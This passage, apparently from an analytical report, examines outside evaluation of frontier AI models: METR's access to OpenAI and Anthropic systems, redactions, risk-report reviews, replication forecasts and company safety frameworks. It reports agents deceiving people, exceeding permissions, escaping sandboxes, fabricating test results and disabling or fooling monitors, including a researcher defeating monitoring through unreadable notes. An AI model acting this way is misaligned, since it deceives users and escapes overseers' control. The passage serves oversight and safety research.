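Arrangements for giving evaluators access to a model are hard to design because evaluators might combine individually harmless outputs to reconstruct parts of it, so somebody has to decide which requests are safe. Charnock and colleagues add that cryptographic tools for checking a model without revealing it are still too inefficient for very large computations.

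*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) says that others often overlook evaluators' own need for privacy. If a test runs on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to see the tasks and train its next model on them. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, keeps some tasks completely private and compares models' scores on them with their scores on the tasks it shares. Much higher scores on the shared tasks would suggest that a model had already seen them.

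### METR's access from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models has grown considerably since 2023, but the time it gets with them has grown much less. OpenAI says that METR and Apollo have used its models' reasoning traces since GPT-5, so the table lists the traces as missing from the two earlier evaluations of OpenAI's reasoning models.

| Model and date of report | What METR received | What METR lacked | Time |
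|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Several early versions | The final version; permission to train the model | Not stated |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | The model and the smaller o1-mini | Raw chain of thought | 6 days; 12 for o1-mini |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | An earlier checkpoint | The version OpenAI released | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7, April 2025 | The model | Not stated | About a week for most of the work |
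| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | The models | Raw chain of thought | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | The model, its reasoning and answers to a checklist | A way to check the answers independently | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | The model and its reasoning | Not stated | 2 weeks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The final version, a "railfree" version, raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up OpenAI's scaffold and answers to a questionnaire | Deep access to OpenAI's internal systems | Not stated |

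In 2023, ARC Evals did not have access to the final version of GPT-4, which was a serious gap. According to OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4, the released model had improvements, such as a longer context window, that bore on some of the weaknesses ARC Evals had found. ARC Evals' finding that GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating therefore applied to a version that customers never used.

By 2026 METR was testing the final version and a "railfree" version, which apparently lacked the usual safeguards and let METR see what the model could do when it didn't refuse. With this access, METR could have ruled out refusals in the server example and found most faults in the test. But the access METR lists for GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't include the weights, earlier checkpoints or permission to train the model, so METR could not have used the method that worked best against sandbagging in Taylor and colleagues'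 study.

METR also concluded that traditional pre-release testing could not show whether later models had learned to evade OpenAI's monitoring, because finding out would require deep access to the company's internal systems. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its first assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

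### Open and closed models

Anyone with suitable hardware can test an open-weight model without permission, a deadline or a confidentiality agreement. Other researchers can repeat the test on exactly the same model years later. If a company withdraws a closed model, nobody outside the company can check earlier results.

Many developers publish a model's weights without other material an evaluator might want, such as the training data, earlier checkpoints or results of internal tests. Outsiders may therefore have complete white-box access but very little outside-the-box access.

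Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it not to refuse, so a low score caused by refusals is no reassurance. Evaluators should measure what the model can do after further training, ideally before release, because an outside group that discovers a dangerous ability afterwards can warn people but nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

A developer can still delay or change a closed model if evaluators find a problem before release, but outsiders seldom see the versions where this would help most. The internal research model behind most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack was not intended for release, so pre-release testing might never have covered it.

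Developers can also withdraw access they previously gave. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given government researchers versions from several stages of development, along with internal security information. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, it later withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the AI Security Institute until after release and limited the model to selected American organisations. The Institute could still find problems after release, but too late to influence the safeguards the model launched with.

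### Standards for access

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, commits the companies that sign it to giving outside evaluators appropriate access, information and time. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations but doesn't specify what kind of access is appropriate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused.

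Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to make "appropriate" more precise:

- AL1: black-box access and minimal information, for minor updates or low-risk models
- AL2: grey-box access and substantial information, for significant increases in capability
- AL3: white-box access and comprehensive information, for step-changes in capability or when the decision to release depends on the result

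Charnock and colleagues count access to helpful-only models and raw chains of thought as black-box, because evaluators still see only outputs. On their scale, METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol was still black-box, though much better than what ARC Evals had in 2023.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent testing organisations, has written its own standard, AEF-1. Speakers from METR, RAND and SecureBio took part in the network's launch event, Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*. AEF-1 calls for enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator is testing, and states that substantially novel systems often need at least 20 business days.

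SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has adopted it. It asks developers for versions without safety filters or safety training, reports which versions it received and for how long, and says publicly if its access was inadequate. It cannot make developers agree to its requests, and its testing of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, ran for only eight days. METR's time with Claude Opus 5.5 in September was also short, at ten business days, or half the period in both standards.

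*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, proposes auditing whole companies as well as individual models. Its four AI Assurance Levels range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The proposal has no legal force. *The Launch of AVERI* introduces the nonprofit Brundage co-founded to make such audits effective and universal. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, is more cautious. Its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessments as a complement to internal ones, for use "where appropriate".

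## Assessments of whole companies and the right to publish

An evaluator who tests a model just before its release cannot affect how the developer has already used it. AI companies use new models for their own coding and research before customers can buy them, and some of these models never go on sale. If a developer gives a model to its staff in February and releases it in May, outside testers who get access in April are too late to affect two months of internal use, and by May the staff may be using a stronger model.

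An agent used inside the company that developed it also starts with much of what METR's rogue agents would have to obtain. It runs on the company's processors, its weights are on the company's servers, and its ordinary work may include changing the software that trains or monitors other models. Whether it could run copies of itself without permission depends largely on the company's monitoring and security, which an evaluator can't examine by testing the model alone.

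In November 2025, METR (2025) announced plans to periodically assess each AI company as a whole for the risk of losing control of its AI systems, then combine the results into a public judgement about the industry.

Evaluators who see only public models can also misjudge how fast AI is improving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models fit a steady rate of progress with one sudden jump. Including its recent internal models makes that explanation much harder to defend, and raises an estimate of the current rate of progress from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to 1.9 times.

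### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's first assessment of this kind covered February 16 to March 16, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. METR also received non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. It wrote a private report for each company, asked the company which non-public details METR could disclose, and then wrote the public *Frontier Risk Report*, which came out in May.

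METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, and how hard it would be to stop. It grouped six key facts under means, motive and opportunity, which correspond closely to the capability, propensity and opportunity described at the start. METR's *Progress Report* gives these main findings:

| Question | Findings for February and March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Means: what could the agents do? | They completed software projects that take experts days or weeks, where progress was cheap to check. |
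| | They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. |
| Motive: would they try something harmful? | On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to finish it. |
| | METR knew of no egregious attempt to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. |
| Opportunity: could an attempt succeed? | The most advanced models needed written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning would probably work. |
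| | Real monitoring systems caught many harmful actions, but their quality varied and agents could disable or fool them. |

The findings on means came from six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' accounts of their own use of agents. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents could recreate programs that would take a person weeks. The challenges ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight.

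To assess motive, METR collected incidents from published safety documents, private reports by the companies and its own tests. It rated each one for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and for deceptiveness, meaning what it did to avoid detection. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox and records this openly in its log rates high on overreach and low on deceptiveness, while one that invents a test result without leaving its sandbox is the reverse. A rogue deployment would need a good deal of both to last.

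The evidence on opportunity came partly from the companies' descriptions of their models. The design of each company's most capable model prevented it from carrying out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. The companies also stated that they had not intentionally trained this reasoning to look legible. Such training would have made the reasoning weaker evidence. METR also had a researcher test one company's monitoring from the inside. The researcher could defeat it with modest effort, but only by planning in notes that the monitors could not read.

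METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or kept one running despite a high-priority effort to shut it down.

This result is more useful than a low score on a replication test because it covers the defenders as well as the agent. It is also less precise, because "plausibly" has no probability attached and the upper limit depends heavily on the agents being poor at stealth. They could get better at it without much warning. METR expected robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026. The attack on Hugging Face in July fits both parts of the conclusion, since OpenAI was slow to understand what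 its agents were doing but could still stop them.

### Reviews of a company's own risk report

METR also reviews risk assessments that Anthropic writes about itself, checking whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion. These reviews take less time than an assessment from scratch, but the company chooses most of the evidence.

The first was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025). Anthropic had argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what Anthropic planned to withhold from the public.

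Anthropic's next sabotage report concerned Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) reviewed two versions of it, dated February 11 and March 3. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. METR published both reviews, with an appendix on how they differed, so readers can also see what it thought of Anthropic's original argument.

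The sharpest disagreement came in May 2026. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had known only what Anthropic presented.

Much of the problem came from a staff survey. METR objected to its small sample, its wording and its coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Suppose that ten researchers all answer that a model can't do their job. By the formula used earlier for repeated failures, up to 26 percent of similar researchers might still think that it could. If one of the ten never answered, the limit rises only to 28 percent. The miscount would therefore make little difference, but the small sample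 could miss a sizeable minority who disagreed. A larger survey would not help if the question was badly worded.

METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. METR accepted the low rating because of evidence that appeared only after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Anthropic therefore had a weaker case when it released the model than the one that persuaded METR.

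Anthropic's August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers February to July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but was less confident in it because models had saturated its best tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have escaped the company's notice, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from other kinds of misalignment. It also lists ways Anthropic could be wrong, such as models being better at covert action, or more often aware of tests, than the company believes. The three claims are not fully independent. If a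 model were better at covert action than Anthropic thought, the first claim would be weaker, and the model might also have hidden its misalignment from the tests behind the second claim and be better at getting past the safeguards.

METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. A reviewer who sees only the report can find a gap in its reasoning but can't discover that a reported result is wrong.

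METR had far more material for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which it published on November 5. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 15 models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report, and the private version helps to explain the disagreement. Publicly, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been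 more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence may well have been true, since 1.97 is less than two. But a reader could reasonably have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5, and no outsider could have corrected that impression without seeing the private estimate. Finding differences like this is probably the most useful thing a reviewer with access to both versions can do.

### Who decides what METR can publish

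METR's right to publish has varied a great deal from one piece of work to the next, even within 2026:

| Work | The company's control over it |
|---|---|
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May | Companies could not block the report, but each could withdraw silently and could redact or anonymise its own non-public information |
| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October | Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part |
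| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |

METR sent the companies a near-final draft of the *Frontier Risk Report* a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval. It made minor edits in response. METR called this a meaningful improvement on arrangements that had required a company's approval, but acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

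The option to withdraw is the more serious limitation. A company could leave for any reason until it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not announce that it had left. All four companies named in the report stayed, but in a regular series of assessments the same option could make the overall results too favourable, even if every published assessment were accurate. Suppose 30 of 100 companies have a serious problem, and half of those 30 withdraw when they learn what the evaluator has found. Of the 85 that remain, 15 have a serious problem, so readers would see a rate of 18 percent instead of 30.

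Redactions are easier to disclose because the evaluator can say that something is missing. In the pilot, METR mentioned them only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It did not tell readers about some interesting supporting details that companies removed. METR reported no important redactions beyond those it noted in the text, but it made its own subjective judgement of what was important.

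Anthropic had a veto over the October review, but Jurkovic and colleagues reported that it made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed during the company's review, although they made minor changes in response to its comments. A veto can still influence a text if the writers avoid claims they expect the company to reject, and comparing drafts would not reveal this.

On October 14, before the review came out, METR published a proposed approach to risk assessment that would let it tell readers whether a company used its right to redact, and whether any finding depended significantly on what the company removed. These terms are stricter than the pilot's, under which a redaction could go unmentioned.

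Anthropic announced its new arrangement with METR a day later, giving six METR staff equipment, office space and access to internal tools. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) compares this access to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team and reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. The company can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

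Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to its safety work. Evaluators would see the private evidence and give the public their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent outside evaluators. It named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as other evaluators, and was in early talks with several more, including Hugging Face.

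An evaluator with this much access needs strict confidentiality rules. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which unreleased model they are studying, and they refer to it by a codename. The rules make leaks less likely, but they also leave fewer colleagues who could spot a mistake before publication.

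### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* was a much larger test of how deep access and redaction work together. METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and did roughly six person-months of work. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

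They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this figure and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Its main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks:

| Way of calculating the change in pace | Current pace as a multiple of the earlier one |
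|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR offered two explanations for why the figure was lower when it included other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

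METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It did not conclude that AI was improving itself without people, since AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

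This affects how long a reassuring result about replication lasts, although it doesn't measure whether an agent can replicate. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had allowed for six months of further progress on the existing trend. Models would make that much progress in a little over three months if they improved 1.9 times as fast, in about four and a half months at 1.3 times the old pace, and in two months at three times. These figures apply only if the skills needed for replication improve at the same rate as benchmark scores, and METR considers the link between its estimate and wider real-world ability uncertain.

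Readers can examine the benchmark estimate but not much of what persuaded METR. METR wrote that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, and Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts among the missing items.

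The missing evidence on bottlenecks matters most for predictions. Readers can use the public figures to judge whether progress has become faster, but whether it will keep accelerating depends on what might slow it down, and Anthropic redacted that analysis. METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might read it differently, but they currently can't see it.

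Two other events during the project bear on its independence. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Separately, a member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and asked a colleague with no conflict of interest to review that person's work.

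### The UK committee's request

On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, reported that Byrne gave the company until December 4 to supply it or justify each redaction.

Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. White (2026), who heads the company's operations in the UK and Ireland, wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. She justified the redactions as a whole rather than individually.

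Byrne (2026) replied the same day and narrowed his request, asking for a copy by December 11 that the committee would keep confidential. He argued that a good reason not to publish commercial secrets did not justify refusing to share them with a parliamentary committee in confidence. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

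Byrne answers most of Anthropic's stated objection, because competitors would learn nothing unless somebody leaked the document. A leak is a real risk, though, and the committee would probably need specialists to interpret technical data that even METR found ambiguous. Anthropic had already shared the same evidence with METR in confidence, so it could presumably let a few members or advisers read the text without keeping a copy. In the United States, Mowshowitz supported a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would make disclosure depend less on the company's consent.

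### Whether goodwill softens the findings

METR has been unusually open about its incentives. The *Frontier Risk Report* acknowledges that METR's need for good relationships with companies affected the project's design, including the silent exit, and that METR had a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. A reader commenting on the report argued that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

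That comment seems right about the balance of power. METR can't do this work without access, while a company that refuses access mainly loses some credibility. The new arrangement may increase METR's dependence, because staff who share an office with the people they assess could find it harder to criticise them. Abdullahi (2026) raised the question of independence in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* as soon as Anthropic announced the arrangement. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally, yet METR uses free tokens from AI companies for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations.

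METR replies that it stands by its conclusions, and that an assessment with disclosed limits is a large improvement on what outsiders had before. Some good evidence supports the second claim. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company, while gathering transcripts for METR, found some that its own search had missed, including the fourth break-in. Preparing for outside scrutiny had therefore exposed the gap before METR drew any conclusions. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in its monitoring of internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its live systems, though METR has not verified this.

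METR's published disagreements are weaker evidence than they look, because they show that it will call a company's evidence inadequate, or dispute whether a company has crossed its own threshold, but can't show what it decided not to write. Disclosing redactions doesn't solve this, because a company doesn't need to redact a claim that the evaluator has already left out. Readers also won't learn about a question that the company removed from the project unless the evaluator mentions it, as METR did with the compute check.

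If goodwill biases findings about rogue deployments, it probably makes them too reassuring, because a company doesn't want customers to hear that its agents could escape its control. METR's conclusion that small rogue deployments were plausible is therefore easier to trust than its conclusion that the agents could not make them robust. The direction of any bias is less clear in estimates of research speed. An early warning threshold gives a company a reason to prefer a low estimate, but a reputation for rapid progress can attract investors and staff.

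Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. A financial auditor can keep a company's records private because investors broadly know which rules the auditor applied. But there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims about it that an auditor could verify. So even if METR were completely impartial, someone reading a redacted assessment would be relying on it both for the facts and for the decision about how much evidence of safety is enough.

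## How policymakers use the reports and how to read one

A company can use an outside evaluator's report to decide whether to release a model, how widely its own staff may use it and how heavily to guard its weights. Officials can use the same report to decide what to ask the company and whether existing rules are enough. A replication result rarely settles any of these decisions, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind no longer treat replication alone as a threshold that triggers stricter safeguards.

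### Replication in the companies' frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides dangerous capabilities into tracked categories and research categories. The tracked categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "High" threshold in any of these, OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it releases the model. Research categories have no thresholds. In April 2025 OpenAI split an older category, model autonomy, keeping self-improvement as a tracked category and making autonomous replication and adaptation a research category.

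OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new since 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It said replication did not yet qualify because the threat models for it were not mature enough, but that it could qualify later. OpenAI did not say which of the five conditions replication failed to meet.

Severity may have been one of them. The framework counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Agents that stole $200 million a year through fraud would need a thousand years to reach $200 billion. Measurement was also a problem in early 2025, because nobody had published an experiment in which an agent broke into a machine and copied its own weights there. Researchers have since measured copying several times, but not how long copies would survive against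 defenders. These experiments weaken OpenAI's reason as it applies to the ability to copy, but not as it applies to the harm that might follow.

OpenAI's definition also leaves a possible gap. Replication counts only if the agent could cause severe harm without using capabilities from a tracked category, so an agent that spreads by hacking falls under the cybersecurity category. That category's High threshold requires attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. An agent that could spread only among weakly defended servers, like those in Palisade's experiment, might meet neither definition. The gap matters less for recent models, because OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) already treats all three models in that family as High in cybersecurity.

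Resource acquisition appears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The highest of its three tiers for loss of control includes models that "can acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures", which is close to what METR means by rogue replication. But OpenAI describes the tiers as exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

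The framework may change again. OpenAI said it needed a broader approach in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published after the attack on Hugging Face. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and was holding back its largest planned training run. An incident and a cybersecurity evaluation led to these decisions, not a replication test. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold, and it then applied its strictest security requirements without waiting for proof.

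Anthropic's original 2023 policy included a replication threshold. It counted a 50 percent success rate on a set of tasks as an early sign of self-replication ability, although the company had not finished designing the tasks. The later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes capability thresholds and planned safeguards in its recommendations for the whole industry. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified its threshold for automated AI research because readers found the wording unclear. Anyone comparing a model with "Anthropic's threshold" therefore needs to check which version of the policy applied.

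Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and run more copies of itself on rented hardware. The company left that threshold out of its February 2025 version. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists Google DeepMind among the companies whose frameworks address the risk of AI improving itself autonomously.

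A company can truthfully state that a model is below all of the company's thresholds even if the model can copy itself to another machine. An official who wants to know about replication therefore has to ask about it separately.

### What laws and codes require of outside testing

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets the strongest requirements for outside testing. Companies that sign it commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. They may skip this if a model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they search early and can't find a suitable evaluator. OpenAI describes its governance framework as the public summary of its safety framework under the Code, but the summary is weaker than the Code's commitment because it states only that the company "may" seek input from outside experts, including third-party evaluators.

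California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that covers their use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require them to hire any. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports, and doesn't require an independent audit.

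A June 2026 US executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the federal government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice, although the order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

None of these laws and codes requires a specific replication test. Even when outside testing takes place, the company and the evaluator largely decide whether it covers replication.

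### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. For an AI agent, the argument usually rests on one or more of three claims: the agent cannot cause the harm, its surroundings would contain it, and it is trustworthy enough not to try. OpenAI lists all three kinds of claim among the possible safeguards against a misaligned model.

| Basis of the argument | Examples of OpenAI's claims | What a replication test can add |
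|---|---|---|
| Unable | The model can't carry out the harmful task autonomously | Direct evidence, if evaluators tried hard to make the agent succeed |
| Contained | Oversight would stop harmful actions; the model lacks the access it would need | Some evidence, if the test includes realistic defences and people who respond |
| Trustworthy | The model applies human values in new situations and follows instructions that rule out harm | Very little, because testers usually tell the agent to replicate |

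An agent's failure on a replication test supports only the claim that it cannot replicate. A company whose agent succeeds loses that support. It could still argue that its security would contain the agent or that the agent would not try to replicate, but it would need different evidence, such as the results of attempts to defeat its monitoring.

Anthropic combines all three kinds of claim in its August 2026 risk report. The company considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to work against a model that was misaligned in all situations without anyone knowing. Anthropic also claims that its threat modelling is sufficient. If the company had overlooked a route to harm, good evidence about the other routes would not help.

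Combining claims reduces the risk most when they would fail for different reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20 percent chance that an agent is more capable than its developer thinks, a 10 percent chance that containment would fail and a 10 percent chance that the agent would try to escape. If these are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.2 percent. If they tend to occur together, perhaps because a deceptive agent has fooled every test, the chance could be as high as 10 percent.

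Companies now rely less on a model's lack of dangerous abilities to show that it is safe. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that the models were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described sandboxes during research, alignment testing and close monitoring of internal use, and protections against misuse after release. Outside tests of a model's abilities can't establish that any of these safeguards work.

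### METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is worth reading closely because METR makes a clear claim of inability and explains its reasoning. METR's *Evaluation reports* dates the assessment to November 19, 2025, and lists it as a partnership with the developer. METR concluded that OpenAI's agents were unlikely to become capable of rogue replication in the next six months if progress stayed on trend. That conclusion combines measurements, assumptions, a forecast and an inference, which are not equally reliable.

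METR measured the model's time horizon as 2 hours and 42 minutes. It then checked how far the figure depended on its own choices.

| Figure | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2 hours 42 minutes (95 percent interval 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes) |
| Seven faulty tasks removed | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Cheating counted as success | About 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Both changes | About 5 hours 15 minutes (2 to 17.4 hours) |
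| Upper projection for April 2026 | 13 hours 25 minutes |
| Limit METR used in its argument | 20 hours |

METR also gave the agent two software projects that it estimated would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. The agent failed all five attempts at each project, including three by an earlier checkpoint. Five failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 45 percent under the formula for repeated failures, so this result adds only modest support.

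The assumptions came from OpenAI, and METR did not verify them. OpenAI said it had not suppressed relevant abilities, had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results. METR looked for signs of sandbagging in 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning and found none. Even if METR could recognise every case, finding none would be compatible with sandbagging in up to 3.6 percent of similar runs. The transcripts also came from two checkpoints and included staged scenarios as well as ability tests.

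For the forecast, METR estimated how fast the time horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing. It added a 60-day allowance because OpenAI might have been using equally capable models internally before the release. It then took a high estimate, the 97.5th percentile of the projections, which gave 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. METR considered most reasonable projections of this kind to be below 20 hours, barring an exceptional breakthrough or an unusually large increase in training compute.

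This margin was narrower than it first appears. When METR removed the faulty tasks and counted cheating as success, the upper end of the interval for the existing model was 17.4 hours, which was above the high projection for the following April but below the 20-hour limit.

Finally, METR inferred that agents with a 20-hour horizon would be unlikely to obtain computing resources and defend them against police and fraud teams. It argued that agents usually do worse in messy real situations than on benchmarks, and that an operation with active opponents would require much more reliability. Both points are plausible, but METR had not tested an agent in such an operation. It also listed tasks that would probably remain too hard, including setting up a language model to keep running through hardware failures. This skill is closely related to persistence, but METR described the task as entirely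 hypothetical and had not built it.

The weakest part of the argument is the inference from the measured horizon to the conclusion that agents were unable to replicate. That conclusion might still hold if the horizon were wrong by a factor of two, but even a perfectly accurate horizon would not establish it if replication turned out to consist mainly of many short tasks.

### Access and approval

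METR also tested the final version for less time than its two weeks with the model suggest. It received an early checkpoint on November 4 and a newer one on November 7, which OpenAI confirmed on November 11 was final. The next day, OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun the tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later, on November 14. METR says it obtained its published results after the warning, except where it clearly refers to an earlier checkpoint.

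OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR had an informal understanding that these staff would check for confidential information, not judge its conclusions, and it did not change its conclusions or tone in response to their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

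### What happened to the forecast

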